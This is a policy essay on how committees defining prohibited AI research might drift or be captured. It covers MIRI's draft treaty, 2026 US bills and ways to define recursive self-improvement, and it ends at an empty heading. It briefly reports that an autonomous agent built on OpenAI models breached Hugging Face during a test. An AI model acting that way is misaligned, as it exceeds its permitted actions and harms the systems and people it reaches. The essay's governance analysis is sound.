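# Committees that define prohibited research: how they drift under pressure and which institutional designs resist it

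## What such a committee would decide, and the case for expecting it to fail

A restriction body is any committee, agency or division with authority to decide which research falls inside a restricted category. The United States set one up for nuclear science with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act made data on the manufacture of atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and a new Atomic Energy Commission decided which parts were safe to publish. Governments have since given similar jobs to bodies in biology, medicine, arms control and environmental protection. Some researchers and legislators now want such a body for artificial intelligence.

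Restricted research is either controlled, meaning that a law or agreement allows it under monitoring, or prohibited, meaning that a law or agreement forbids everyone from doing it. A restriction body's mandate is the task and powers that its founding text gives it. A mandate is unclear when its key words do not settle ordinary cases, such as a faster training method, a cheaper chip or a program that writes research code in AI.

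### Why restrict research as well as computing power

Plans to slow AI often begin with computing power, because it is comparatively easy to track. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, a handful of companies make them, and engineers can count the arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in a training run. A government could cap the size of training runs without judging anyone's ideas.

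Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give this as the reason a cap on computation is not enough by itself. They work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. By artificial superintelligence (ASI) they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

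Scher and colleagues worry partly that training keeps getting more efficient. On the estimate they use, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft sets a ceiling on training at 10^24 operations and requires no approval below 10^22. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today could be trained without approval in a little over four years. (If the number only halved each year, it would take between six and seven.) Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds for a while, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues think undesirable in any case.

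Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of average progress, and the next jump of that size might come with little warning. An approach outside deep learning, the method that dominates AI today, could also need far less computation from the start, in which case inspectors would learn very little from counting chips. Hardware research is a related concern because more efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

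All this assumes the cap is worth having. Someone who thinks ASI is remote or harmless has no reason here to accept it, and Scher and colleagues themselves call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea". But anyone who wants a lasting limit on capability has to either deal with research somehow or accept a limit that loosens every year without anyone deciding to loosen it.

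### Article VIII and the Research Controls division

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most developed proposal of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, which others could join later. The council would govern by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary*, and a Coalition Technical Body would work under it. Nobody could train a model using more than 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the limit is lower than the amount used to train models that were already public in 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist and offer the text as something to build towards.

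Article VIII of the draft deals with research, as does Article VIII of an earlier draft treaty that accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two articles are nearly identical in structure, and the changes in wording reflect judgement calls.

| Subject | Book treaty | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Overall test | Research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities or undermines the treaty's measures | Only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification |
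| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency | Improvements that would "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation it takes |
| Distributed training | All distributed or decentralised methods, and methods for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, or that aim to evade the compute thresholds |
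| AI outside machine learning | All of it | Only what meets the overall test |
| Chips | Better fabrication; faster or more efficient designs | The same |
| Specific applications | No exemption in the article | Permitted and encouraged where they do not advance general cognitive capabilities |

The newer draft is much narrower than the book treaty. Scher and colleagues want to leave useful AI alone, and they list medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and task-specific robotics among the work that may continue. The book treaty only requires an official to decide whether a method makes AI development more efficient. To stay narrow, the newer draft qualifies its restrictions with adverbs, so the official also has to decide how much more efficient, and compared with what.

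Suppose a researcher finds a training trick that reduces computation by 20%. The book treaty plainly covers it. The newer draft covers it only if 20% is a dramatic reduction, and most people would say it isn't. But five such tricks in a row leave 0.8^5, or about a third, of the original computation, and that reduction equals a year of the algorithmic progress the article is meant to prevent. An official who judged each trick separately could approve all five without making a decision that looked wrong. The exemption for applications has a similar weakness. It permits scientific discovery, and a system that is good at scientific discovery in general may well be good at AI research.

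The Research Controls division, a unit of the Technical Body to which each member state sends a representative, would decide such cases. The division sorts all restricted research into controlled and prohibited. The home state monitors controlled research and opens it to the division's review. Prohibited research is banned throughout the coalition, as is funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made the list this long to cover work that crosses borders, such as a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

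The division may also interpret and modify both the boundary of restricted research and the line between controlled and prohibited work. Grounds for doing so include "changing conditions" and a request from a researcher, an organisation or a member state. The Executive Council can veto changes, but the Technical Body's director can make emergency changes to key thresholds for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. The same group of state representatives would therefore write the definition and apply it, and the people it restricts would have a formal way to ask for a looser one.

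Much else in the draft depends on that definition. Under Article IX, each state has a domestic agency that explains the categories to researchers and punishes violations. The Research Controls division develops checks such as interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. That seems reasonable as far as head counts go, but an interviewer can find out whether someone did prohibited research only if both of them know what is prohibited.

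Scher and colleagues cite the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that makes everyday decisions about what counts as a nuclear secret, as a model for the division. The comparison is fair for the routine part of the job but weaker for the starting position. The government controlled nuclear weapons research almost from the beginning, while Scher and colleagues concede that AI know-how has already spread through the private sector.

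### Three premises

The case for expecting such a body to go wrong is short.

1. Nobody can fully specify the forbidden category in advance, so a committee has to have discretion.
2. Most of the pressure on that committee will run towards less restriction.
3. A bad boundary can easily pass for a good one.

If all three hold, the committee will probably go wrong, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

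The first premise looks strong. People have suggested tighter definitions, such as requiring every project to declare one specific task, but each still leaves somebody to judge the hard cases. Scher and colleagues also say the list of restricted research would need updating as conditions change, which involves discretion too.

The second premise rests on incentives. A company or state that wants to run a particular experiment gains a lot from a permissive ruling and knows exactly which ruling it wants. A strict ruling slightly lowers the chance of a disaster, a benefit spread across everyone. Expertise also favors permissive rulings, because the people who best understand a new training method mostly work for the companies that want to use it. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson used this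 gap in expertise to argue against regulation in September 2026, saying Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people pushing the frontier.

Still, there was pressure on both sides in 2026. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes as a request for government help in building tools to pace automated AI development. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. So "mostly" is the right word in the premise. Public alarm can create a committee, but it is much less clear whether the alarm would still be there three years later, when the committee met to decide if a 20% saving was dramatic.

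The third premise matters most, because without it the public could catch a failing committee and correct it. If the Technical Body raised the training threshold from 10^24 to 10^25 operations, anyone could see that the limit had become ten times looser. But if the Research Controls division quietly adopted a lenient reading of "dramatically", the text would stay the same and outsiders would have little to notice. A year without a dangerous system would be weak evidence that the boundary was sound, since the same could happen under a boundary that prohibited nothing if nobody happened to make a breakthrough that year.

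A committee can fail in several ways, but loosening a boundary is not always a failure. A revision is a change that is based on new evidence about the risk and that the committee explains publicly. Drift is the loosening or emptying of a boundary without such evidence, whether by decision, reinterpretation or failure to update it. Capture is the repeated steering of a committee's decisions away from its public purpose and towards an interest it should restrain. A paper boundary exists in writing but stops little of what its drafters wanted to stop, and a committee can produce one on its first day without drift or capture.

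Much also depends on the default, which is what happens to a piece of research when the body does nothing or cannot agree. Under the Atomic Energy Act the default was secrecy, so a deadlocked Commission would have kept restrictions tight. A deadlocked body lets everything new through if the default is permission.

The obvious way to test the argument is to look for counterexamples, meaning bodies that had serious responsibility, had to develop policy under an unclear mandate, faced strong pressure and still did well. If there are several, good design can overcome the difficulty that the three premises describe, but if there are none, a research ban that relies on a committee has a serious problem. Members of the Technical Governance Team have said in reply to this worry that they do not yet have good answers about what the details of Article VIII should be, and that the question may become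 a project of a couple of months.

### Proposals as of December 2026

During 2026, proposals to restrict AI research moved from drafts like MIRI's into American bills and international appeals, which mostly called the research to be restricted "recursive self-improvement". The term refers to AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of it. Definitions differ on how much human direction the process can involve, so whether a ban would apply to anything that exists today depends on the definition used.

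Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, uses a demanding definition of recursive self-improvement. In September he described it as "AI that can train itself" with people no longer doing the training, and said nobody could build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Congressman Pat Harrigan, promoting a different bill that same autumn, said AI was already beginning to play a role in building the next generation of AI. Both can be right, but a committee with the term in its mandate would have to choose between banning something hypothetical and banning something companies are doing now, and every company it regulated would have a preference.

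Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would leave much of that choice to an agency. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes a ban on recursive self-improvement and on models that, without human involvement, alter their basic goals or the controls for containing them and switching them off. The ban would lift only once federal safeguards are in place and an agency has approved the activity. A new federal agency would write the safety rules and license both training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report directly to it. The body that grants approvals would probably settle what the statute's definition means in practice. The default is strict, because the ban would stay in place if the agency did nothing.

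The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, got further. Both chambers received a version in late September, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that each then went to a committee. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, restrict systems that could help create it, and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Advanced systems are generally those that took at least 10^25 operations to train, which is ten times MIRI's ceiling. The department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. If the threefold estimate is right, the secretary would have to cut it by two thirds each year to keep the same capabilities covered, so leaving it unchanged would let the bill's coverage drift.

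The sponsors' materials describe superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, along with systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. A system that only equals people at most things falls under the first wording but not the second. This may just be loose summarising, and a court would go by the bill itself, but it shows how much can depend on a word or two, even when the sponsors want a strict law.

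The AI Kill Switch Act would govern AI systems in operation rather than research, but it contains the clearest example of a boundary that looks sound and leaves out a case it should cover. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the definitions seem to exclude the event that prompted the bill. A journalist could spot this because the event was public and the text was short, and neither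 would be true of most rulings by a research committee.

A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, track AI self-improvement without forbidding any of it. That would make the work close to controlled research, as defined above.

Outside the United States, heads of state issued a joint statement in September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a response written for the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, welcomed world leaders' calls for an international governance institution. It went further by repeating an appeal by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Somebody would have to decide when the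 research is good enough, and that is the work of a restriction body, even if nobody has proposed creating one.

None of the American bills had become law by the end of the year. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord in September, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and built largely around internal and external audits. Sanders and Casar's bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress when AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* covered its launch. Democrats have since won both chambers and take over in January 2027, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but Trump remains president and has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

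So far, the United States and China have agreed to begin a dialogue on AI risks, a step Trump and Xi Jinping took at their September summit. Khanna has asked for a working group of technologists from both countries to draw up common safeguards. In early December he told a hearing that a treaty should include global pauses on recursive self-improvement and on artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that exceeds human capabilities. He also conceded that with Trump in the White House a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" (IANS, *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*).

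## Ways to define forbidden AI research

Whether a committee needs discretion, as the first premise holds, depends on how good a definition anyone can write. Drafters have five main options.

- By outcome: forbid research that leads to superintelligence, or to some other result people want to avoid.
- By purpose: forbid research that people do in order to make general AI more capable.
- By method: forbid particular kinds of work, such as new training algorithms.
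- By measurable input: forbid work that uses more than a set amount of something, usually computation.
- By permitted list: forbid every technique that is not on an approved list.

A hypothetical project helps to compare these definitions. A university group that wants better enzymes trains models on protein sequences for two weeks, using four H100s (Nvidia chips that the field uses as a unit of computing power). Along the way, it finds a training method that achieves the same accuracy with 40% less computation. The group has no interest in language, but the method works just as well on text, so a company could use it to train language models more cheaply. If algorithms normally become three times more efficient each year, a 40% saving equals five to six months of progress.

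Google researchers built the transformer for machine translation, which most people in 2017 would have called a specific application. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight chips. MIRI's draft agreement would start monitoring training runs at 250 times that amount.

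| Definition | Usable before the work? | Dangerous work covered | Harmless work caught | Evasion | Protein project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Only as a forecast | All, in principle | None, in principle | Easy: dispute the forecast | Unclear until someone tries it on text |
| Purpose | Yes | Openly declared work, but no accidental discoveries | Little | Easy: state another purpose | Allowed |
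| Method | Yes, for familiar kinds of work | Depends on the wording | A lot, if the wording is broad | Moderate: work just outside the wording | Forbidden only under broad wording |
| Input | Yes | Large experiments and final training runs | Some large scientific models | Easy at small scale, hard at large scale | Allowed |
| Permitted list | Yes | Every new technique within the list's scope | Most new techniques | Hard, unless a new technique passes for an old one | Forbidden at large scale until listed |

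### Outcomes

Defining forbidden research by its outcome targets the harm people fear, but it can make the law apply too late. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals that define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as whatever AI companies build that could lead to human extinction. Under such a definition, nobody could prove a breach until the extinction had happened, and then nobody would be left to enforce the law. Laws in other risky fields penalise an earlier step. Under European data protection law, a company can be liable for weak security even if nobody has broken in, and US export-control law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

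The lawyer was partly answering Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had looked for the real obstacles to a ban in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) and asked whether fuzzy definitions matter when ordinary law is full of them. The lawyer replies that society can survive a court confusing murder with manslaughter. People also risk prison under criminal law, which gives them a reason to stay well clear of borderline conduct. An AGI ban would more likely follow the EU AI Act, which relies mainly on fines and bans the sale or use of certain systems but not their development. Companies would then treat the ban as multinationals treat tax law, and the lawyer guesses that multinationals get away with perhaps 80% of what tax law is meant to stop.

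This is a strong argument against the crudest outcome definitions. It is weaker against Article VIII of MIRI's draft, which restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI", because an official can apply those words in advance by forecasting, though the forecast may be bad. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls predicting the downstream effects of research "inherently difficult". For example, an official who read the protein group's grant proposal would expect the research to lead to enzymes.

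The lawyer would prefer exact thresholds, like the 8 kg of plutonium or the 300 km missile range used in nuclear arms control. These examples fit slightly less well than the post suggests, because neither is a treaty ban. International inspectors use the plutonium figure to plan their checks, and the missile figure comes from a voluntary export arrangement. The general point about measurement still seems right, but the AI thresholds that the post offers as illustrations are capabilities that only a finished system has, such as copying itself, acquiring resources or systematically deceiving people. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they settled for limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict what an AI will be able to do before it is trained. Research comes even earlier than training, and the protein group's paper describes a method, so there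 is no system to test.

### Purposes, and how weapons law handles them

An official can apply a purpose test to a grant proposal, and the test permits nearly all harmless science. It also permits the protein project, because the project's actual purpose is enzyme research. A company that wanted better training methods could fund a dozen protein groups and state the same purpose.

The main treaties on biological and chemical weapons define what they ban by its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that peaceful or protective work cannot justify. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. As a result, neither treaty needs amending when a chemist invents a new poison, and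 a state cannot evade the ban by changing one atom in a banned molecule.

The references to type and quantity matter because they give inspectors some physical evidence against which to check a stated purpose. A hospital can explain a few vials of botulinum toxin, which doctors use as a medicine, but not a barrel. A training method has no quantity, and its description takes up the same few pages whether its inventor wanted to design enzymes or build superintelligence. The nearest substitute is probably the equipment, since a protein research group would have to explain why it had 20,000 chips but not why it had four.

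The US select-agent rules, which govern laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, take almost the opposite approach. They include a very short list of experiments that a laboratory may not do without prior approval. One long-standing entry covers deliberately making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug, if the pathogen is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make disease harder to control. Another covers making DNA that contains the genes for toxins with a lethal dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight.

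A biologist could check most planned experiments against those two entries in a few minutes, which isn't true of the conventions' purpose test. But the entries miss a lot, including work that makes a virus spread more easily between mammals. The entry on drug resistance also covers work that "could" make disease harder to control, so applying even a list this short requires a forecast.

### Methods

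An AI equivalent of the select-agent list would name research methods. This works reasonably well for familiar methods, such as training one model across many scattered sites. It works much less well for improvements in general, because the drafter has to write a description broad enough to cover ones nobody has invented yet.

A rule against new ways of training language models would allow the protein project, but a rule against new ways of training neural networks would ban it, along with a good deal of research on medical scans and weather forecasts. A rule against all the kinds of changes that have driven progress so far would cover most of machine learning. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and sorted them into changes to architecture, data, the computation needed for each training step, the planning of larger models, the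 use of many chips at once, and the training process itself.

Drafters can narrow the wording with adverbs, as Article VIII does, but that hands the decision back to the committee.

### Computation

Scher and colleagues defend their numerical caps on training computation partly by arguing that a cap avoids disputes about qualitative language. They cite as precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A cap on computation is similarly easy to state, and inspectors can apply it before a training run begins.

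A compute threshold works badly as a definition of forbidden research. Barnett used the papers that introduced each of the 36 innovations to estimate the total operations in their experiments and the power of the hardware. As Scher summarises the result, about half of the innovations needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 operations in total. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft agreement monitors training runs only above 10^22 operations and requires owners to declare clusters only above 16 H100-equivalents, so researchers could have developed about half of these innovations without crossing either threshold.

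The protein group would also stay below the monitoring threshold. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, four H100s running for two weeks perform about 5 × 10^21 operations, which is half the threshold even if the group uses all of that compute on a single run.

Even lowering the cap to the amount of computation that trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have blocked only about half of the innovations. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check that the answer is unchanged without training a whole model. Some of those nine do need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among many chips, took almost no computation to develop but used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a cap on hardware would have caught it but not a cap on operations.

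The estimates could be too high or too low. Barnett could count only published experiments, which leaves out failures and most of the later testing at larger scale, and he had no data from closed companies such as OpenAI. But researchers with less computation would probably waste less of it, so the innovations may have needed less than the papers used. Among innovations that need a non-trivial amount of computation, the amount has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median one in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, and a cap at that level might then slow research noticeably.

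Scale also matters because, according to practitioners, many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones. Scher cites recent work finding that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. So anyone who wanted to know whether the protein method helped a frontier model would eventually have to test it in a large training run, where inspectors could see it. A limit on computation works reasonably well for restricting the use of discoveries but poorly for restricting the research that produces them.

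Discoveries that do get out can greatly reduce the computing needed to train a model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a version of Llama 3.1 that took about 31 million on better chips and performed no better. The elevenfold gap is only a rough indication of what better methods can save, because some people doubt DeepSeek's figure and the models differ in several ways.

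### Permitted techniques

MIRI's draft covers part of this gap with a list of allowed techniques. A training run above 10^22 operations may use only methods on the list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must check the code and approve the run in writing. The protein group could still invent its method and tell people about it, but no company could lawfully train a large language model with it until the method was on the list.

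This definition covers more dangerous work than the other four, at least for large runs, because it applies to any new technique, even one that officials don't recognise as dangerous. Harmless new techniques therefore have to wait as well. If the protein group wanted to train a much bigger enzyme model with its own discovery, it would need the Technical Body's permission first. The draft lets the body create exemptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles, though somebody has to decide what those exemptions cover.

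Someone also has to decide what counts as new. Training programs differ in hundreds of small ways, and a company could describe the protein method as a minor variation on a listed algorithm. The draft requires the Technical Body to approve in advance some "small modifications" that developers may make during a run. Scher describes a related check, in which inspectors would confirm that every algorithm is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. To judge a method irrelevant, an inspector has to forecast its effects, the same task that made outcome definitions hard to apply. Inspectors also can't check a data centre they don't know about.

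### Benson-Tilsen's candidate tests

After MIRI published its draft, Benson-Tilsen suggested half a dozen tests for identifying AGI research. They were deliberately rough and meant to prompt better ones. He wanted a politically viable category that covered most or all of the dangerous work, and he was willing, with some regret, for it to include harmless research too.

Some tests are based on what researchers say or what their finished system does, and the protein project would probably pass them. One test could require researchers to declare a specific task, with very broad ones like predicting text ruled out. Designing enzymes is specific enough. Another could require them to explain, in terms from their own field, why the work is promising. The protein group could do this honestly, although a reviewer might question a proposal with ten pages on optimisation and one on biology. In a third,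 a red team, meaning people whose job is to find harmful uses, could try to make the system perform certain forbidden tasks. A protein model would pass because it can't write software or plan a cyberattack.

Tests of the underlying technique are stricter. Benson-Tilsen suggested forbidding searches over very rich spaces of algorithms, and anything that strongly speeds up an existing search. Training a neural network is arguably a search for a program that fits the data, so the protein method is forbidden if 40% counts as a strong improvement. He also suggested lesion experiments, in which researchers remove the knowledge specific to their field and show that the system stops working. The trained protein model would presumably pass because it is useless without protein data, but the training method would fail because it never depended on proteins. The result therefore depends on whether an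 official tests the model or the training method.

The most promising idea is the copying test, which bans a system if it works well when other researchers copy it into another domain. It tests for generality, which made the protein method dangerous, and it would ban the project. Other people can repeat the experiment to check the result.

It has serious drawbacks, though. Most good tools in statistics and computing transfer well to other uses, so an unqualified version would ban many of them. The test also works only once the method exists. The experiment that shows whether a protein method works on text is the kind of research the law would forbid, so an authorised laboratory would have to run it. This testing could be part of the review of papers before publication, which Scher lists among 28 ways to verify research restrictions. Reviewers would try each new training method on a small,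 standard language model. They would miss methods whose benefits appear only at large scale, and the inventors would already know what they had found.

### Drawing the line at recursive self-improvement

Many of the proposals from 2026 restrict who may do the research, whatever its subject. Under a ban on recursive self-improvement, the protein group could publish freely because people made the discovery. The ban would apply if an AI system found the same method by itself and used it to train its successor. This approach is appealing because it leaves research by humans unrestricted.

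People mean very different things by the term. Mint reports that some leading companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others count only fully autonomous work. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, complains that people apply it even to AI that makes human researchers more productive. Anthropic uses a demanding definition, which Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) gives as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Fortune (2026) describes the idea as AI building the next generation "with little human intervention", which allows some human involvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses both "RSI" and "full RSI" without defining either, yet proposes that governments require companies to publicly track their progress towards it. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety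 policy, quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), focused on speed and described the risk as misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress.

A definition of recursive self-improvement that counts any AI contribution would already cover both OpenAI and Anthropic, while one that requires full autonomy would cover neither. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. But people still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Mint reports that Anthropic says its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

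Anthropic has two measures, speed and autonomy, that seem to give different answers. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, cites Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The essay also cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. A committee that measured speed might therefore find the company at the threshold, while one that measured autonomy would find it still some way off.

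*Iron Makes Iron* proposes separating weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. In strong recursion, the technology itself plans and carries out the development of its successor. The essay supports laws against handing AI development over to AI but opposes banning weak recursion, partly because every leading company's safety work now depends on AI. This is a fair objection to the broadest bans, but the essay also accepts that weak recursion could bring faster gains than any seen so far, including in dangerous fields such as chemical design. Banning only strong recursion therefore addresses the fear of losing control of AI development much better than the fear that AI will become very capable too quickly.

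It would also be easy to dodge. A company could have one employee approve each step so that no step was fully autonomous. The essay addresses this by calling for human control in fact as well as in name. An inspector would have to find out how often the employee rejects a step and how much he or she understands before approving one.

In 2026 policy researchers were still working out where to draw the line. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* covers AI that improves its own architecture, training process or code enough to be "meaningfully more capable", and then uses the improved version to improve further. The institute expects this to happen through many compounding improvements rather than a single breakthrough, so there may be no natural place for a line. It sees no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause, and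 it started the project, with an $875,000 grant, to develop such signals. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson examines how to distinguish ordinary AI development from recursive self-improvement.

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, introduces a taxonomy of these activities. It finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also finds no systematic reporting on how much research the companies have automated, how much computation goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement comes from AI's ideas. A committee would need those figures to apply even an excellent definition.

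### How much is left to judgement

The best available rule probably combines a list of permitted techniques with a test for new ones. Large training runs could use only listed techniques. In smaller runs, researchers could work freely but would have to submit new training methods for a standard copying test before publishing them. A method would be forbidden if it cut the cost of training a reference language model by more than a fixed percentage.

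If the cut-off were 5%, for example, the protein method would clearly fail. The official who runs the test doesn't need to guess what the group intended or where its work might lead, and another laboratory could repeat the measurement. The first premise looks too pessimistic for cases like this.

Somebody still has to choose the 5% and decide whether to count small savings together so that a series of 4% improvements doesn't get through. Somebody also has to pick the reference model, replace it when it goes out of date, and decide which papers count as describing a training method, in a field whose top conferences draw around 70,000 people by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The list of techniques needs additions, and the exemptions for medicine and driving need limits. Because these decisions are about the rules, there would be far fewer of them than there are research projects,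 and many would produce a number or a list entry that outsiders could read.

The test also assumes that dangerous research will look like a better way to train today's models. Scher and colleagues want to be able to restrict other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI and genetic algorithms, if those seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Such an approach might have no training method that anyone could apply to a language model. The committee would then have to rely on forecasts of where the research might lead, with very little to measure.

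## Drift and justified revision

Two committees that restrict the same kind of research could start with identical rules, loosen them five times in ten years, and end with identical rules. The first might have made its changes after safety experiments, and the second after complaints from laboratories. Anyone who compared only their rulebooks would think the committees were equally good.

The minutes would help an outsider tell justified revision from drift, but they aren't enough. Complaints can contain good evidence, because the people who work under a pointless rule are often the first to notice that it's pointless. The second committee could also have cited a study for each decision, since someone can usually find one. And the first committee might have loosened its rules whatever the experiments showed. Revision differs from drift in what the committee would have done if the results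 had been bad. An outsider therefore needs a record of what the committee planned to do in that case, written before anyone knew the results.

Complaints about cost are harder to classify. Suppose a safety rule turns out to cost ten times what its drafters expected, while the danger seems unchanged. Loosening the rule may be sensible, and legislatures routinely make such trades. But a committee whose mandate is to judge danger drifts if it loosens the rule on its own authority, because it has learned nothing new about the danger. It could instead refer the question to whoever wrote its mandate.

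### Four routes of gradual change

Political scientists have a more detailed vocabulary for slow changes in rules. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) describes four kinds of change, taken from earlier work by Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen. The antitrust and minimum-wage examples below come from *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015).

| Route | What happens | Example | Equivalent for a research boundary |
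|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Market institutions overtaking state control in China | A voluntary code replaces a ban |
| Layering | Additions change how the old rules work | School vouchers on top of a system of neighbourhood schools | Exemptions pile up around a ban |
| Conversion | People put the same words to a new use | Companies using an 1890 law against business trusts to hinder labour unions | Officials use a safety-testing clause to approve ordinary development |
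| Drift | The words stay fixed while the world changes | The US minimum wage losing value as prices rise | A cap on training computation stays put while algorithms improve |

These political scientists use "drift" only for the last route. Here it covers any loosening by one of the four routes that new evidence about the risk does not support. A loosening by any of the four could also be a justified revision. For example, if new experiments suggest that the models are less dangerous than people feared, a committee might leave a computation cap unchanged while algorithms improve and explain its reasons publicly.

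Mahoney and Thelen also predict which route is most likely. If opponents can easily block formal changes, people who want change will add layers to a precise rule and let a vague one drift. If opponents are weak, a precise rule will probably be replaced, and officials will convert a vague one to new purposes. MIRI's draft would give its Research Controls division plenty of discretion over vague words, so under their theory either drift or conversion is most likely, depending on how easily other states could block a change. Both leave the text unchanged, so anyone who monitors the boundary by reading the text would miss the shift.

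Drift in the narrow sense also takes very little effort because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, people who want it only need to prevent an update. But a fixed rule can also become too strict if the evidence changes. American biologists thought this had happened to them by 1977.

### From moratorium to rulebook

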